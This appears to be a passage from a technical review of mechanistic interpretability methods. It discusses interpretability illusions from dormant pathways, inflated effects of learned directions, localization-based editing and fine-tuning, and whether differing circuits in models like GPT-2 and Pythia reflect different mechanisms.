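| A city's language, Llama-3.1 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
| Position of the answer, colour questions, Qwen-2.5 | 78 | 78 | 81 |
| Carry, Llama-3.1 | 54 | 53 | Not submitted |

The gains on cities are large, and most of them do not need the extra network. For the carry there was no gain.

More flexible methods also give weaker evidence. Arad and colleagues cite work by Sutter and others showing that a sufficiently expressive non-linear method can find almost any variable, including ones the model does not have. As with probes, the method may learn the variable instead of finding it in the model. A useful control would be to apply the same method to a network that cannot do the task, where high accuracy would have to come from the method.

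### Dormant pathways

Even a linear swap can produce the right answer through a route the network does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$h = (x,\, 0,\, x), \qquad y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 h_2 + h_3 = x$$

Only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output. The output does not depend on $h_1$, and although it depends on $h_2$, that unit is dormant because its value is always 0.

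With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the hidden vectors are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Patching $h_3$ gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Patching along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, even though this direction does not include $h_3$. The patch uses the difference in $h_1$ between the two inputs to activate $h_2$. Patching $h_1$ or $h_2$ alone would not change the output.

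Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They swapped the order of the names and measured how much of the logit difference each patch removed. At 100 per cent, the model no longer prefers either name on average.

| Patched activation, last token | Reduction in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| Layer 8 MLP, all neurons | −8% |
| Layer 8 MLP, direction learned by DAS | 46.7% |
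| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, whole vector | 123.6% |
| Residual stream after layer 8, direction learned by DAS | 140.7% |

Patching the whole MLP slightly helped the model, consistent with earlier work that had found no important role for it. Yet one direction inside the MLP appeared to carry the order of the names. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 neurons to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on later layers. Removing the part of the direction that lies in those dimensions eliminated most of the patching effect. That part had no effect by itself, so it must have been supplying the variation that activated the rest of the direction.

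Makelov and colleagues regard the residual stream direction as a success because it lies between the heads known to write the information and the heads known to read it, and because further experiments supported its role. They expect misleading directions to exist in almost any MLP between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

### The reply and its crux

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition of an illusion is too broad. They argue that it can count even intuitive and desirable explanations as illusions, so the proposed test can reject explanations that Makelov's team would accept. They attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions, but credit the examples with moving the field forward.

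The three-unit network shows why the definition is difficult. Its units are only one choice of axes for the hidden vector. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that one can rotate the axes so that the supposedly illusory direction carries the signal and the other two axes become the disconnected and dormant pair. Both descriptions fit the network's input and output equally well. They answer that a real transformer does not allow this rotation, because it would have to mix neurons inside an MLP with the residual stream outside it.

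Alternatively, the MLP might contain two directions that both carry the order of the names but cancel each other's effects, and the patch changes only one of them. On this view, the patched direction represents the variable, although the MLP as a whole contributes nothing. Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLP layers would contain pairs that cancel this neatly. The dispute matters less to someone looking for the location that produces the model's answer, because the MLP as a whole does little under either interpretation.

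### Directions with larger effects than the whole activation

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, study the comparison between a learned direction and the whole activation. Their result follows from the attribution formula. If $g$ is the gradient and $\delta$ is the change in the activation, patching along a unit direction $d$ has the approximate effect

$$e(d) = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \delta)$$

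For any complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $g \cdot \delta$, the estimate for the whole activation. One direction's effect can therefore exceed that estimate only if the other effects add up to a negative number. In the three-unit network, $g = (0, 2, 1)$ and $\delta = (4, 0, 4)$, so the whole activation has an effect of 4. The directions $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0, 0, 1)$ each have an effect of 4 as well, and the remaining direction, $(1, -1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, has an effect of −4.

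The largest effect of any single direction is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(g \cdot \delta + \lVert g \rVert \lVert \delta \rVert\right)$$

which is about 8.3 here. Patching along that direction would raise the output from 1 to 9.3, although the network outputs only 1 and 5 on the two inputs. A training objective that rewards ever larger effects favours such directions. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps rewarding a higher probability for the desired answer.

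Tanyel and Ayvaz tested fourteen models on 90 tasks, including versions of number agreement in which only the subject's number changes. On a sentiment task in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction in the last layer's output, trained with cross-entropy, changed the log odds three times as much as replacing the entire input did. Training directions to match the effect of the full replacement removed most of the excess across the models.

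Inside the networks, patching along directions trained with cross-entropy had a larger effect than patching the whole activation at most sites. It also had effects at some sites where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, mostly by changing where later heads attended. A map of these effects would mark locations through which the information does not normally pass.

By this standard, the score for the residual stream direction that Makelov's team considered a success is also inflated, at 140.7 per cent compared with 123.6 for the whole vector. The direction may still be the right location, but the extra 17 points are not evidence for it. Comparing a direction with the whole activation is also not sufficient, because the misleading direction in the three-unit network has exactly the same effect as the whole activation and would pass. Removing the part of the direction that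 later weights map to zero would expose the problem.

Ordinary attribution scores for whole components avoid this problem, because nobody trains a direction to maximise them. It can arise at the next step, when researchers search a high-scoring component for the direction that represents the feature.

### Editing at a located site

If a location stores a fact, changing its weights should be a good way to change the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and others tested this assumption on factual recall. They located facts by adding noise to the input and restoring clean activations, and then edited the weights of different MLP layers. The localization results did not help predict which layer was best to edit when replacing an old fact with a new one. In one variant of the task, the localization results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted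 success far better.

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction is approximately equivalent to a rank-one edit, a simple change that some editing methods make to a weight matrix. An edit can therefore work by activating a dormant pathway in a layer that never stored the fact it changes.

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) strengthens the objection. It uses training to find the best possible edit at a given location, and reports a case in which such edits at random locations worked as well as adjusting the full model. A successful edit is therefore little or no evidence that the location encodes the behaviour. In the agreement example, one could train a late MLP to favour "are" after every subject, and the edit would succeed without changing the site that stores number.

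More recently, in *Addressing the Reasoning Gap*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) use attribution to choose a whole circuit to edit. They focus on questions that combine several facts. A typical clean prompt is a question about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country of citizenship, and the corrupted prompt replaces Santos with Lionel Messi. They score the edges with EAP-IG, keep the top few thousand, and train small corrections to the weight matrices in the resulting circuit.

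The table gives the percentage accuracy on such multi-step questions after an edit. CaKE trains on additional multi-step examples, and ROME makes a rank-one edit to an MLP.

| Model | Circuit editing | CaKE | ROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 50.4 | 35.0 | 15.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 49.0 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 59.3 | 56.3 | 23.2 |

The lead over CaKE shrinks from 15 points in the smallest model to 3 in the largest. On direct questions about the edited fact, CaKE did better in both GPT-2 models and about equally well in GPT-J.

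Unlike many editing studies, this one compared the located edges with other choices. On 1,000 cases in GPT-2 Large, the results were:

| Trained part | Direct questions | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit from EAP-IG | 73.2 | 67.7 |
| The same number of random edges | 26.4 | 15.1 |
| All MLPs | 58.9 | 26.0 |
| The whole model | 61.4 | 39.3 |

The difference from random edges is large, so the scores help to choose where to train. But the random edges match the circuit only in number. GPT-2 Large has about 810,000 edges by the counting method used for GPT-2 small, and a random 4,000 of them would reach nearly three quarters of the inputs to attention heads. If the method trains every matrix that a selected edge touches, choosing edges at random trains most of the model, so it is odd that the result is so much worse than training the whole model. A better control would match the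 number of trained parameters in each layer and the mix of heads and MLPs.

The results on small circuits suggest that direct and multi-step questions rely on different parts of the model. With only 100 to 300 edges, accuracy on direct questions stayed at about 62 per cent, while accuracy on questions that combined four facts fell to about 25 per cent. Zhao and colleagues interpret this to mean that a few edges store the fact and many more route it. The experiment is consistent with that interpretation, but it measures where training works well. It does not test representation, which would involve swapping the fact or its intermediate result between inputs.

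### Fine-tuning located modules

Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026), in *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, use attribution scores to decide which parts of an image model to fine-tune. They score whole attention heads and MLPs before the model has learned the new task. Because there is no meaningful answer to attribute at that stage, they attach a random classifier with weights close to zero and take the gradient of its output. The corrupted image is usually the clean one with its patches shuffled, but for mammograms they blank out a square. They average the absolute scores over 32 images, divide by the number of parameters in each module, and train the highest-scoring modules.

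On a mammography task with 15 per cent of the parameters trainable, modules chosen by EAP-IG gave an accuracy of 66.1 per cent, compared with 65.9 for EAP and 65.7 for RelP. The 0.4-point spread would be about three of the dataset's 704 test images, so it is very weak evidence about which method locates features best. The comparison also did not include randomly chosen modules.

Kialy and Ben-Artzi did test random modules elsewhere, on a subset of the CIFAR-100 image dataset. With the same number of trainable parameters, random selection reached 79.8 per cent and EAP-IG reached 90.4. On a bird-recognition task, training the selected 5 per cent of an image model for five epochs gave 79.1 per cent, while training the other 95 per cent gave 77.4. They also compared their selection with two methods that choose weights by gradient size. Across six tasks, with about the same share of the model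 trainable and 35 epochs of training, their selection averaged 77.8 per cent and the other two methods averaged 76.3 and 75.2.

These controls support using the scores to choose which modules to train, but they are weak evidence that the chosen modules represent anything specific. Selections made with two different random classifiers had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.26 to 0.38, compared with 0.10 to 0.16 for random selections. Averaging the scores over as many as ten random classifiers changed accuracy on the CIFAR-100 subset by at most 0.1 points. Many different selections therefore seem to work about equally well. Kialy and Ben-Artzi do not interpret individual modules or claim that the selected set is a causal explanation of the model.

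## Whether different circuits mean different mechanisms

Low overlap between two circuits may not mean that the model uses different mechanisms, because the search may have picked one of several sets of edges that would all have worked. Suppose a researcher finds one circuit from agreement sentences with common subjects, such as "keys", and another from sentences with rare subjects, such as "sextants", and the two share only half their edges. The model may still handle common and rare nouns the same way. Wu and colleagues, however, take low overlap between circuits for different sentence templates as a sign that the model itself uses different circuits.

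### Copying common and rare words

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this inference by changing the words in a task while keeping the required computation the same. Each prompt has five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again. The model must predict the target word next. The corrupted input replaces the repeated words with other random ones.

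The team sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the Pythia models' training text. Each band spans a factor of about 3.5 in frequency and contains 703 lowercase words, with the same mix of word lengths. All the words in a prompt come from one band, except in a control condition that samples from all four in proportion to frequency. The team used ACDC to find 75 circuits, covering five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, five conditions and three fresh datasets per condition. The four larger models copied at least 92.9 per cent of targets correctly in every band, while the smallest copied 30 to 67 per cent correctly.

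In every model, two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands, and the difference was statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words also tended to be larger. Someone looking only at the edges might conclude that these models have special mechanisms for rare words.

### Testing each circuit on the other words

A cross-condition transfer test runs a circuit found on one kind of input on the other kinds. Bayat Makou and colleagues also applied the idea to the edges that made the circuits differ. They started with the edges found in all five conditions, added those found in only one, and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the other four. The transfer efficiency is

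$$\text{TE} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the edges' own condition}}$$

It is 1 if the added edges help equally everywhere and 0 if they help only where the search found them. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

| Model | Jaccard similarity, same band | Jaccard similarity, different bands | Gain, own condition | Gain, other conditions | TE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
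| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 | 0.93 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 | 0.96 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 | 0.94 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 | 0.97 |

So edges that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. Adding the same number of random edges gained only 1 to 3 points.

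By themselves, the edges found in all five conditions kept 71 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14 per cent in the largest. A shared core of edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99 per cent of circuit performance in the models above 70 million parameters.

Much of the variation between circuits came from the search. Between 87 and 93 per cent of the edges specific to one condition appeared in the circuit for only one of its three datasets. In Pythia-1.4B, three circuits for the same condition shared only 21 to 27 per cent of their edges, yet each worked about as well on the other datasets as on its own. The circuits may have varied because most condition-specific edges had EAP-IG scores that ranked them near or beyond the cut-off for a circuit of the same size, where small changes in the data can decide which edges are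 included.

A small advantage of 1.6 to 2.9 points remained on the edges' own condition. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute it to using corrupted activations as replacements, because it disappeared when they used zeros. But with zeros, the added edges gained less than half a point in the three largest models, so there was almost no gain to compare. With mean activations, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant. The data therefore don't rule out a slight specialisation.

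Whole circuits also transferred unevenly between bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two rarer bands scored 92.1 per cent on the two more common bands, while circuits from the more common bands scored 71.7 per cent on the rarer ones. Part of this gap reflects the difficulty of the rarest band, on which even its own circuits scored only 79.9 per cent.

The team repeated the main tests on agreement sentences in which a noun closer to the verb has the opposite number from the subject. Transfer efficiency was 0.94 to 0.99, and edges found in most conditions again recovered nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. But circuits from different bands overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated runs on one band, so there was little structural difference to explain.

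### A control with two different rules

Broad transfer would mean little if the tests could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which rule applies. Under the first rule, the model must find an earlier occurrence of the query token and copy the token after it. Under the second, it must ignore the prompt and answer from a memorised table.

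In six of the seven models that learned both rules, removing the attention heads in the last three of the four layers impaired copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs in those layers did the reverse. So the team knew before searching for circuits that the two rules relied on different components.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule had an average similarity of 0.789, compared with 0.211 for different rules. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.056, so edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. So the tests can detect a clean split between attention and MLPs. But a pretrained model might separate two computations less neatly, for example by using different directions within the same heads, and this control does not show that the tests would detect this.

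### Keeping selected edges or selected nodes

Transfer results also depend on which edges the test leaves intact. Edge-level evaluation gives clean activations only to the selected edges. Source-level evaluation gives them to every outgoing edge of any node that has at least one selected edge. In GPT-2 small, if a circuit included a single edge from the embedding, source-level evaluation would give clean activations to all 445 of the embedding's edges.

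In the copying experiment, source-level evaluation raised the apparent accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. In Pythia-1.4B, a set of edges that was about 12 per cent accurate appeared about 97 per cent accurate. Source-level tests can therefore hide missing connections and make two circuits look interchangeable only because they select the same nodes.

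Ablating nodes is a coarser test than ablating edges, but it does not always give the higher score. On the hand-found IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues recovered a substantially higher share of the logit difference when they ablated edges than when they ablated nodes. A likely reason is that keeping every edge of a node can restore connections that work against the right answer, which lowers the logit difference. Any comparison of circuits should use the same rule throughout, and only the edge-level rule tests the specific edges selected.

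### The check with EAP-IG

ACDC removes edges one at a time, so its results may not hold for circuits built from attribution scores. Bayat Makou and colleagues scored the edges in all 75 settings with EAP-IG and built circuits of ten sizes from each set of scores. At equal size, these circuits had Jaccard similarities of only 0.28 to 0.60 with ACDC's. The EAP-IG circuits had no consistent advantage on their own condition, and the largest advantage in any model at any size was 4.6 points.

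This supports the ACDC result only weakly. At ACDC's circuit sizes, most of the EAP-IG circuits could barely do the task, so they had little ability to transfer. To reach half the full model's accuracy, they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges, or 14 to 27 per cent of the graph in the larger models. Circuits that large might transfer well even if smaller parts of them were specialised. The check does show that the lack of specialisation is not limited to the edges ACDC selects.

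### Several circuits for one task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, went further and deliberately searched for circuits with as little overlap as possible. They learned masks over the edges of GPT-2 small, much as Edge Pruning does, but set every excluded edge to zero. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with an added penalty

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e)$$

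where $E$ is the set of all edges, $R$ is the set already used, and $\sigma(l_e)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the search favours keeping edge $e$.

On IOI, this gave one circuit of 1,158 edges and another of 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every test prompt, although they shared only 96 edges, a similarity of 4.1 per cent. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits had similarities of 5 to 11 per cent.

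These circuits are not independent routes that can replace each other in the full model. When Chen and colleagues removed the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about chance, even though the remaining graph contained all of the second circuit except the 96 shared edges. Either the shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is inactive.

The team also ran the search 20 times per task. On IOI, 7,382 edges appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence against a common core. But 20 random circuits of that size would almost certainly have no edge common to all of them, and the search penalised reused edges. The 11 edges alone were still over 90 per cent accurate, which looks more like a small core with many optional additions.

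Within that core, three edges were enough for 86.7 per cent accuracy. They lead from the embedding to the first MLP, from there to the value input of head 7 in layer 10, and from that head to the logits. This is surprising because Wang and colleagues had classed this head as one that lowers the correct name's logit. Plausibly, with its queries and keys cut off, the head attends equally to every position and lowers the logit of each name in the prompt. The wrong name occurs twice, so the head lowers its logit more. If so, the three edges get the right answer by a calculation that the full model does not rely on, and their accuracy is weak evidence of how GPT-2 solves IOI.

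The number of valid circuits also depends on how much of the model's behavior a circuit must reproduce. With Edge Pruning, the least similar pair of IOI circuits had a similarity of 0.34 when circuits had to match the model's whole output distribution, and 0.064 when they only had to get the answer right.

Other methods also produced varying circuits. ACDC produced different circuits when Chen and colleagues changed the order in which it visited the heads in a layer, and EAP did so when they changed only the names in the prompts.

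They also prove that, under certain assumptions, different sets of edges can add up to nearly the same output. Suppose six edges each add 1 to the logit difference, and the model answers correctly whenever the total is above 2. Any three edges are enough, so two circuits can both work without sharing an edge, even though the model uses all six. Each circuit is then a sample of a single mechanism spread over all six edges, rather than a mechanism by itself.

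### Consistency and specificity

Two tasks can also have nearly the same circuit without being solved in the same way. Li and Subramani tested this on six tasks and five models. Besides consistency, the share of an example's circuit that recurs across the task's examples, they measured specificity between tasks. They set the activations of each task's circuit to zero and compared the damage. The specificity gap of task $A$ is

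$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. A gap of zero means that removing the task's own circuit does no more harm than removing another task's.

| Unit and scoring method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLPs, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLPs, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
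| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLPs were stable across examples but hardly specific to their tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them whole MLPs. Removing that many MLPs would probably damage performance on almost any task. Addition was an exception, because the components that distinguished its circuits from those of other tasks accounted for 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks.

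Neuron circuits were specific but inconsistent. Each example's circuit contained the top 10 per cent of neurons, at least 22,000, so many of them probably ranked close to the cut-off and moved in or out of the circuit between examples for no important reason. Sparse features did not solve the problem, since in Gemma-2-2B they were about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent.

### Redundancy, search noise or a real difference

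Two sets of prompts can yield different circuits for at least three reasons. The search may choose arbitrarily among edges that matter little. The model may have several routes to the answer, each sufficient by itself. Or the model may really compute the answers differently for the two sets, perhaps in a way that only finer units reveal. The table shows what each explanation predicts in a simple case.

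| Test | Noise in the search | Redundant routes | Different computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the search on similar prompts | Circuits vary just as much | Circuits may vary just as much | Circuits vary less than between the sets |
| Run each circuit on the other set | Works | Works | Fails |
| Remove one circuit from the full model | Both sets fail | Both sets survive | Mainly its own set fails |
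| Swap an intermediate activation between the sets | Works | Works if both use the same route | Fails where the computations differ |

The copying results are most consistent with noise in the search. The circuits varied between repeated runs, but they transferred well and were necessary. Removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to at most 0.44 per cent in the other six. Bayat Makou and colleagues say that their results are also consistent with several independent routes in the model, but do not prove that these exist.

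Direct searches for a backup circuit have found little so far. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed a faithful EAP-IG circuit from each of four models and ran EAP-IG again on what was left. The new circuits had near-zero faithfulness. A backup could still exist if it has many more edges or if finding it takes a different search objective.

Disjoint groups of components with the same effect are weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested all 4,096 subsets of 12 selected neurons on two-step questions, such as a riddle whose answer is "Scar" and whose intermediate step is "Simba". Overwriting a few neurons with their values from the question about the intermediate step often made the model give that step as its answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where overwriting all 12 did this, two subsets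 with no neuron in common could each do it alone. However, a model with a spare route to the right answer should have kept that answer when one route was disturbed. The effects of the neurons roughly added up, and disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less confident. Both findings suggest that many neurons each contribute a little, and that a small combined effect is enough to change the answer.

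For some tasks, different circuits do seem to reflect different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B lists of objects in boxes and asked what a particular box contained. A circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The circuits for the two positions had a similarity of 0.41. Circuits for different frequency bands in Pythia-1.4B were slightly less similar, yet their specific edges transferred almost completely, so ranking the two cases by overlap alone would have put them in the wrong order.

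A transfer test can also show which part of a computation differs. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared text and image versions of the same tasks in vision-language models and swapped parts of their circuits. The parts that processed the question and produced the answer were interchangeable, even though they overlapped by only 12 and 38 per cent. Swapping the parts that processed the text or image itself reduced faithfulness to the level of a random circuit.

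Two circuits with similar accuracy can still behave differently on individual examples. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that circuits found for one task under different analytic choices were functionally uncorrelated, with a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.015. In the copying experiment, pairs of circuits in the four larger models were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples, but these figures are not corrected for chance. Two circuits that are each right 90 per cent of the time, and whose errors are independent, would agree on 82 per cent of examples.

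Swapping internal activations could provide more direct evidence, if the swap comes early enough. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band. In models above 70 million parameters, the output followed the second prompt's target at least 94 per cent of the time, about as often as for swaps within a band. But they made this comparison at the layer where swapping worked best, which was close to the output (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, for example). By then the stream may contain little more than the finished answer, so the result shows that the model stores answers in a compatible form across bands, but doesn't show that it computes them in the same way.

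The bands did differ in some finer details. The models reached their final prediction later for rare words than for common ones, and attribution was spread slightly differently over token positions in each band. ACDC kept or removed each edge at all positions together, so the circuits could not show such differences. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that Franco and colleagues found that the same IOI head can carry different internal signals for different templates while keeping its general role. Swapping those signals between templates, at the head's output and before the answer has formed, would test whether later components can use them interchangeably.
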